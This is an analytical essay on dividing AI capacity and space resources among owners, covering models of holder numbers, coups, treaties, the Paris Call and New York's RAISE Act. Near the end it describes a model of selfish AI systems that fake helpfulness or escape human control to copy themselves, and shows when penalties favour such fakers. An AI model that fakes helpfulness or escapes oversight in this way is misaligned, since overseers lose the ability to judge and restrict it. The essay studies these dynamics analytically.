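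Destroying a star system's inhabitants may be much easier than capturing the system, because a projectile doesn't have to stop. Fired from ten light years away at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch. Blackmail could therefore be a serious danger even under defence dominance, which here means that resources are hard to seize. Defence dominance would keep the ruthless from taking over other owners' stars, but perhaps not from extorting a share of what those stars produce.

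If seizing stars is impractical, conquest and growth can do little to change the shares once every star has an owner, so the rule that first divides the stars matters enormously. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming celestial bodies but sets out no way of dividing them. If nobody agrees on a rule, stars will go to whoever arrives first, which rewards owners that sacrifice everything else for speed. An auction held before anyone leaves would turn each owner's wealth at that moment into a permanent holding. An equal division among all living people would create billions of small holders, who could then trade.

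An auction would appeal to the reformer because owners that want only a comfortable life near home would bid for the Milky Way and leave remote galaxies cheap. An owner that cared about remote galaxies could then buy a great many with a modest fortune. Such a rule also needs an enforcer only at first, while the owners are within reach of one another on Earth and can still punish a cheat. After the settlers have arrived and fortified themselves, distance becomes the main protection for their claims.

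### How many holders are enough

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses such an auction to examine how many people should share power after AI has advanced very quickly. The essay divides powerholders into three types. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, which the essay treats as the correct goal. *Rivals* want the same remote resources for something incompatible, such as untouched wilderness or endless copies of themselves. *Easygoers*, who far outnumber both, care mainly about their own neighbourhood. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals all have equal means, they divide the remote galaxies between them, and the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

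Suppose that each holder has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and a chance q of being a rival, and that nothing of value happens if neither is present. With N holders, the expected share is

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

The first factor is the share that bodhisattvas can expect if at least one bodhisattva or rival is present. The second is the chance that at least one is present. In Forethought's main example, p and q are both 1 in 10,000. The middle column of the table shows the formula's results for that case.

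| Holders | Expected share of possible value | Same, if 1 holder in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Up to about 10,000 holders, adding more raises the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva. Beyond that, there probably already is one, and a new holder is as likely to be a rival as another bodhisattva. The bodhisattvas' expected share stays at 50%, and adding holders only makes the result more predictable. The actual share typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points with 100,000 holders and by about 3.5 with a million.

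Nobody knows the value of p. Forethought guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people would commit most of their resources to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a p between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. Each tenfold increase in the number of holders makes it likely that at least one is a bodhisattva across another tenfold range of p. On average, each increase therefore adds about the same amount of value, until there are 100,000 to a million holders.

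The result is sensitive to rivals. If 1 holder in 100 is a rival and 1 in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the share never rises above 1%, however many holders there are. Holders might still do well by pooling resources for something they all value a little. Suppose each has one unit to spend and values a unit spent on the common project m times as much as one spent on a private project, where m is less than 1. If all N contribute, each gains m × N and gives up 1, so the deal is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m. Five owners would make this deal only if each valued the common project at least a fifth as much as its own, while a million could fund one that each valued a millionth as much. But larger numbers also make narrower deals possible. Twenty holders from two countries might do better to fund two rival national monuments than one project for everybody.

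Forethought expects variety to improve reflection too. Most of the benefit comes from replacing a lone ruler with ten to a hundred holders who disagree and talk to one another. Adding more holders, up to about 10,000, also raises the chance that somebody will have AI search every moral tradition for insights the others have missed.

However, each added holder might be a *destroyer*, someone able and willing to ruin everything, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. The right-hand column of the table assumes that one holder in a million is a destroyer and that a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. The best number of holders is then about 27,000, and the expected share is lower with a million holders than with 10,000. Forethought puts the rate of destroyers anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, which gives a best number of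 around 10,000. It thinks a single holder probably couldn't do so much damage, since the others would see the danger and demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system.

Taking these effects together, Forethought arrives at between 10,000 and a million holders, and its author suspects that the true figure is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of people who seize it. They also assume that good things don't lose value as their quantity grows, and that holders differ from one another as much as two random people from the world's population. This last assumption is weakest for small groups, because a hundred colleagues who took over a country together might bring little more variety than one of them would alone.

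The first column of results is for holders picked blindly. If a reformer could recognise a bodhisattva and make it one of the five owners, and the other four were easygoers, B/(B + R) would be 1 and the remote galaxies would all go to good use. Having many owners is a very inefficient substitute for judging individuals when a reformer is able to judge them.

Having many holders also helps only if they survive. If fair luck reduced 10,000 holders to one before anyone divided the galaxies, the survivor would be a bodhisattva one time in 10,000, so the expected share would fall from 43% to 0.01%. Wide ownership therefore brings the benefit the model predicts only if there is defence dominance or an agreement with the same effect. Growth luck is less harmful, because the number of owners with good values matters more than their size, but it also tends to leave one owner with nearly everything.

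### The case for starting with the holders

Forethought concludes that coups by small groups deserve more attention than slower trends such as rising inequality. In its model, reducing the number of holders from many thousands to five destroys almost all the value, while reducing it from eight billion to a million destroys little.

One critic of Kulveit and colleagues guesses that everybody losing control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For everyone to lose out, the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have to lose out too, and they have protections that ordinary people lack. Their machines could warn them, and they would be few enough to negotiate with one another. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in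 a single race. At worst, they could shelter somewhere safe while their machines competed, then collect the proceeds later.

The critic also argues that work on preventing coups has to come early, while work on slower problems can wait for better tools. A gradual loss of influence gives people years to notice it, study it and use AI to respond. A coup may be irreversible by the time anyone can see it, and the plotters will resist every attempt to prevent it.

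The factor of ten is a personal guess about how likely the outcomes are. That is only part of what a reformer needs to know, because working on a likely disaster is a poor use of effort if nobody can prevent it. The argument about timing also applies poorly to some competitive dangers, because a race that ends in disaster gives no more warning than a coup. It is still a good argument for doing some things first. Rules about who can instruct an army's machines are easy to write now and may be impossible to pass once somebody has the machines.

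### Objections to choosing the holders

Many people distrust attempts to change who holds AI capacity because nobody knows whose values are good. When a reformer swaps one of the five owners for another, the expected score rises by 12 points if the swap adds a likeable owner and falls by 12 if the reformer mistakenly removes one. A reformer who is right 60% of the time gains 2.4 points on average, a fifth of what perfect judgement would gain. Two reformers with opposite preferences can also use up all their resources undoing each other's work.

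The best reply is to choose owners in a way that requires less judgement. People who disagree about the ideal owner may agree that a sadist or somebody content to see the world end should not own AI. Those who can't agree even on that might accept having more holders, since each person can hope that some will share their values. But adding holders works only if good values are common enough. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in a million, 10,000 holders picked at random achieve only 1% of the possible value.

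A more political objection is that choosing who holds AI capacity is itself a grab for power. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees of the body meant to restrain the company. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the founders' extra votes were intended to insulate them from shareholder pressure, which may protect a good mission or a bad one. Governments are no more neutral, since the authority that would let Washington break up a dangerous company also let it punish one for criticising the president's administration.

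Defenders of this kind of work can answer that leaving the allocation alone favours whoever is ahead. They can also prefer rules that name no winner, such as a limit on an owner's size or a ban on secret loyalties, and ask whether they would accept the same rule if an opponent enforced it. That test would rule out many campaigns, including most attempts to install a particular likeable owner. It can't fully remove the difficulty, because whoever enforces a size limit on the largest owner has to be strong enough to defeat that owner.

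Early holders may also sell or rent out their capacity, or lose control of it. SpaceX built enormous data centres for its own AI and now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. If the likeable owner has a 5% chance each year of losing control, it has a 60% chance of still having control after ten years and only 8% after fifty. A reformer who spent everything on that owner would gain influence over a division of space in 2036, but hardly any over one in 2076.

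Some legal arrangements can make control last. The power to appoint directors can outlive any holding of chips, particularly when newly issued stock can't dilute it, and a trust can bar its trustees from selling. But these arrangements protect bad owners as well as good ones. A reformer could instead focus on when the owners' shares of AI capacity will stop changing. If the reformer expects a lasting division within ten years, the present owners are worth changing. If it is likely to come much later, an agreed rule for dividing resources would probably do more than adding another good owner.

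## Changing the terms of competition, and how the two approaches interact

The reformer's other option is to leave all five owners in place and make it safer for them to act on their values. Assadi argues that in the long run only three conditions could allow this. A world government could ban practices that help owners compete but nobody wants. Strong coordination among several powers could enforce the same bans without a common ruler. Or a strong defensive advantage could let each owner ignore what the others do. If none of these conditions ever holds, Assadi expects competition to produce an evolutionary future that almost nobody would have chosen.

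Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary. A government that sets up a market so that companies compete for customers has chosen that competition for a purpose. A settlement among the five owners that fully satisfies none of them also counts as chosen, provided they would have accepted it at the start.

### How the three conditions might arise

Luck could produce a kind of world government, because an owner that ended up with everything would have no rivals. Faster growth in one country could do it too. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. If the ratio of that country's economy to the rest of the world's grew by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach about 75%, which might be enough to rule the world with the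 right weapons. States might also give up power voluntarily, perhaps under the influence of a movement nobody has heard of yet. In the year 600, someone wondering who would rule the Middle East would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a million years of such rule would be a small part of the time Earth can support life.

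Defensive advantage has a precedent. The farmers who displaced foragers on the major continents couldn't reach the most remote islands until ships improved. Some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean still live as foragers.

Modern countries have plenty of freedom without any of the three conditions. Many regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and lighter rules could make them richer. But Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. People today live far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus if there is a limit to the wealth that a given stock of resources can yield. Technology also changes too fast for the practices best suited to one period to spread everywhere before the next begins, but they will have time to spread if progress slows. So reformers can't assume that competition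 will stay loose just because it has been loose for a few centuries.

### A lower bound on the danger

Assadi turns the three conditions into a way of estimating the risk:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose a reader puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems before any of this matters, the overall probability falls to about 17%.

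The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier failures. If the world's powers never formed a government, they probably distrust each other, which also makes strong coordination less likely. If this raises the reader's second figure from 60% to 80%, the product rises from 21% to 28%.

The product is a lower bound because the three conditions make choice possible but don't guarantee it. A world government, for example, might drift or might not understand the consequences of its decisions. But this assumes that competition always prevails when all three conditions fail. A reader who thinks owners would keep enough freedom half the time even then, as countries seem to now, would halve the product.

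Assadi concludes that people should dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That is right, but moderate confidence in each condition can add up to high confidence that at least one will hold. Someone who gives each condition a 78% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones fail, gets a lower bound of only about 1% on the chance of an evolutionary future.

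### Agreements that rivals can check

Coordination doesn't always need a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves.

Rivals with more at stake than a day's fishing face two main obstacles to a deal. One is private information. Two states could avoid a war by agreeing on who would probably win and dividing what they both want accordingly, but neither can prove its strength without exposing its weaknesses. Assadi suggests that cryptography might help, because some methods let a party prove a single fact without revealing anything else. The other obstacle is commitment. If two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning, they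 could give it 60% of the disputed territory. But that state would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

A deposit can make a promise more credible. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a large sum in advance and lose it if they cheat. In the two-owner race over safety tests, an owner that cuts its tests while its rival is careful raises its expected share from 49% to 54%. If inspectors caught all cheating, each owner would have to deposit just under 6% of the world's AI capacity, or about a ninth of its own holdings, to remove that temptation. If they caught only half, the deposit would have to double. Whoever holds the deposits must also be strong enough to stop either owner from taking them back.

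Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce a treaty, as Assadi suggests, but each would worry that the other had sabotaged the design. A programming contest in 2015 showed that sabotage can be hard to spot. Entrants had to write software that would check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead during disarmament, while secretly letting one side cheat. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

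Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will coordinate easily by showing one another their code, as some people expect. Today's systems are neural networks, whose code may reveal little more about their intentions than a brain scan reveals about a person's. Technology might also help deceivers as much as it helps inspectors.

Greater wealth might also make agreement easier. If owners value each extra unit of capacity less as they get richer, they have less to gain from a fight and more to lose. This would apply to the founder's family once it had everything it could use, but not to a creed that wanted to convert every galaxy.

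### Limits on AI and on expansion

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to keep people influential as machines take over their work. One group of proposals would track the problem. Governments could record AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, or count the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. They could also measure how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still follow them.

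Governments could also limit AI directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively to support people and subsidise their work. They could strengthen people's position too, for example by making democratic procedures faster and more representative. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for ordinary people's interests and keep up with opposing AI systems. Giving everyone a capable delegate would change how AI capacity is distributed, since each delegate needs computing power and follows its own user.

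Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit disadvantages those who follow it, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries that accept it may fall behind those that refuse. Suppose four of the five equal owners adopt oversight rules that make their yearly growth factor 5% lower, while the fifth refuses. After 27 years, the fifth owner will hold half of the world's AI capacity. Because the rules bind only the owners who accept them, they create the kind of selection that the reformer wanted to remove.

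Agreements are even less use against an owner that values expansion for its own sake. Somebody would have to prevent such owners from arising or stop them while they were still weak. Joe Carlsmith mentions bans on creating them and enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, military build-up and even technological progress. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority with these powers would need extraordinary foresight, and would have to watch for dangerous changes inside itself without stopping all growth and learning. Carlsmith warns that reformers tend to imagine their favourite version of such an authority, but the real one might be tyrannical, or as stagnant and incompetent as a monopoly that crushes every newcomer.

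Assadi shares the worry about a world government and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a global tyranny might be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

The stronger selection is, the more risk of tyranny is worth taking. In the five-owner example, a future scores 100 if the likeable owner prevails and 40 otherwise. Suppose a world authority could remove the likeable owner's disadvantage but might become a tyranny, which scores 0. If the disadvantage is 50%, removing it raises the expected score from 41.9 to 52, so the authority is worth creating if the chance of tyranny is below about 19%. If the disadvantage is only 5%, the score rises from 50.8 to 52, and the chance of tyranny would have to be below about 2%. Assadi thinks coordination among several powers may be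 the more promising route.

### The Paris Call and the state laws

On 9 November 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration agreed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies.

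The developers promise to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also commit to common methods of evaluation and to sharing information about serious incidents. These promises could help rivals learn whether others are being careful, and any later agreement would need that knowledge.

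But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it. SpaceXAI is not listed among either the signatories or the non-signatories. Of the five leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. By Epoch AI's estimates, those two used just under half of the five developers' combined computing power at the end of 2025.

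American states have gone further by passing laws with penalties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they may help New York regulate, but they won't show the public or rival companies who has been careless.

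Fines under New York's law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest company that counts as large under the law, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. That would hardly matter to a company that expected to gain several percentage points of the world's AI capacity by breaking the rules. Enforcement is also just beginning. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and the state's attorney general set up a separate AI enforcement unit in November.

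California's similar law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027. None of these measures yet requires rivals to slow down together or limits how much capacity an owner can hold.

### What happens when restrictions end

Lo and Zhao model how restrictions affect a population of AI systems. Some systems spend part of their resources helping people, while selfish ones spend everything on making copies of themselves. People limit how many copies a system can make if they judge it selfish. But people sometimes misjudge systems, and a selfish system can also spend resources to fake helpfulness or to copy itself where people have no control.

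In one example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%. People misjudge one system in ten. If the penalty is a 10% cut in copying, openly selfish systems still grow fastest. If the penalty is 30%, helpful systems keep 87% of their potential growth, compared with 85% for fakers, 80% for escapers and 73% for the openly selfish. If the penalty is 90%, fakers grow fastest, because people sometimes penalize helpful systems by mistake.

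In this example, real helpfulness wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If people misjudged one system in 20, real helpfulness would win at any penalty above about 11%. Similarly, heavier fines under a treaty among owners might mainly encourage them to hide what they do, unless inspectors also get better at telling honest owners from cheats.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only while it is in force. Once the restrictions end, selection favours whichever type grows fastest without them, regardless of the mix they left behind. The decline can be hard to notice at first. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations to each human generation, helpful behaviour still averaged at least 87% of the total in the first human generation after the restrictions ended. Its share was falling towards a level between 20% and 48%, and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close.

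In the model, helpfulness lasts if people keep rewarding it. Systems of the same type share hardware and software, so they can all fail at once, and people can choose to restore the ones that helped them. A type that includes some helpful systems is therefore more likely to survive a failure. This works only while the systems need people's help to recover and people can tell which ones deserve it. If the rewards are in place before the restrictions end, there is no period in which selection favours complete selfishness.

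People may also become less able to restrict AI as it becomes more reliable, because they lose their ability to manage without it. Lo and Zhao suppose that keeping this independence reduces people's growth by 30% but protects them when AI fails. If failures happen in 6% of human generations, selection favours keeping 20% of this independence, and less if failures become rarer.

These results are about AI systems, but temporary treaties among owners have the same problem. Without luck, a likeable owner that starts with a fifth of all capacity and falls 5% behind its rivals each round holds 2% of capacity after 50 rounds. If a treaty protected it for the first 30 rounds and then lapsed, it would hold 8%. The treaty would help most if something else made the owners' shares permanent before the treaty ended.

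### Comparing the two campaigns

The reformer still has to choose between adding a second likeable owner and removing the likeable owners' disadvantage. The table shows the chance that likeable values eventually take over, calculated with the fixation formula for five owners.

| | 5% disadvantage | 50% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither campaign | 18% | 3% |
| Second likeable owner | 37% | 10% |
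| Disadvantage removed | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

If the disadvantage is 5%, the second owner adds 17 percentage points more than removing the disadvantage does. If it is 50%, removing it adds about 10.3 points more. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and let q be the chance that the disadvantage is 5%. The second owner is then the better choice when 17q is more than 10.3(1 − q), or when q is more than about 38%.

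Running both campaigns under the large disadvantage raises the chance from 3% to 40%, a gain of 37 points. Separately, they would add 6 and 17 points, or 23 in total. The combined gain is larger because a second likeable owner adds 20 points, rather than 6, once its values no longer put it at a disadvantage. If the disadvantage is only 5%, running both adds 22 points, barely more than the 21 points the separate gains add up to.

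This comparison ignores how much effort each campaign takes and how likely it is to succeed. At q = 50%, the second owner would add 12.7 points on average, and removing the disadvantage would add 9.4. If removal were at least 1.4 times as likely to succeed for the same effort, it would be the better choice.

Removing the disadvantage might also be hardest where it matters most. Assadi points out that if competition overrides people's decisions, they should doubt that they can stop it. If a treaty always succeeds when the disadvantage is small, but only one time in three when it is large, its average gain at q = 50% falls from 9.4 points to 3.8. A partial success would also achieve much less. A treaty that cut a 50% disadvantage to 25% would raise the likeable owner's chance from 3% to 10%, about as much as adding a second owner would.

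A reformer who learned the size of the disadvantage before choosing would gain 17.9 points on average at q = 50%, compared with 12.7 for always adding an owner. The reformer could look for evidence in how much business careful companies lose, or how often they fall behind after a delay.

The table also leaves out the damage that competition does no matter who wins. Suppose the owners' values are neutral, but racing creates an 18% chance of a disaster that scores 0. If an agreement would cut that chance to 2%, as in the two-owner race, it would raise the expected score by 8.3 points, while a second likeable owner would raise it by 9.8. So a reformer might reasonably choose the agreement even if selection had no effect.

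### How each campaign changes the other

Competition already under way will partly determine the initial allocation. Suppose a careful company would have a fifth of all AI capacity if everybody tested their systems properly. If its rivals cut their tests and each race lowers its odds by a third, it will have 7% after three races. A safety rule that applied to everyone from the start would therefore achieve some of what a campaign to change the holders would. But rules can also favour the wrong holders, since a common pause protects whoever is leading when it begins, and expensive tests may keep out newcomers that the reformer would prefer.

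Who holds AI can also affect the terms of competition, so it can matter a great deal which owner the reformer replaces. Suppose the disadvantage is 50%, and a treaty that would remove it needs the signatures of all five owners, but the creed alone refuses. If the reformer replaces the dividend owner with a second likeable one, the chance that likeable values take over rises from 3% to 10%. Replacing the creed instead raises it to 40%, because the treaty can then go ahead. Even replacing the creed with an owner whose values the reformer disliked would help if that owner signed, since the treaty alone would raise the chance to 20%. An AI-enabled coup could also end the competition, but someone willing to attempt a coup would then choose the terms.

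Having more owners makes it more valuable to remove a small disadvantage, but it also makes a treaty that needs every signature harder to reach. If a fifth of the owners are likeable, removing a 5% disadvantage raises the chance that their values take over by 2 percentage points when there are five owners and by 14 points when there are 50. If each owner would sign with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all five sign 77% of the time, but all 50 sign only 8% of the time. The expected gain from proposing the treaty is then about 1.5 points with five owners and 1.1 with 50.

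Spreading AI among thousands of holders, as Forethought favours, would therefore need a form of restraint that no single holder can block by refusing. Majority voting would meet that need if the majority could enforce its decisions, and so would defences that small holders could afford. Five owners could manage with a treaty, but if one of them later gained most of the capacity through luck, the others might no longer be able to hold it to its promises. A limit on each owner's size would protect the treaty from this, so a rule about who may hold AI capacity can also keep the competition restrained.
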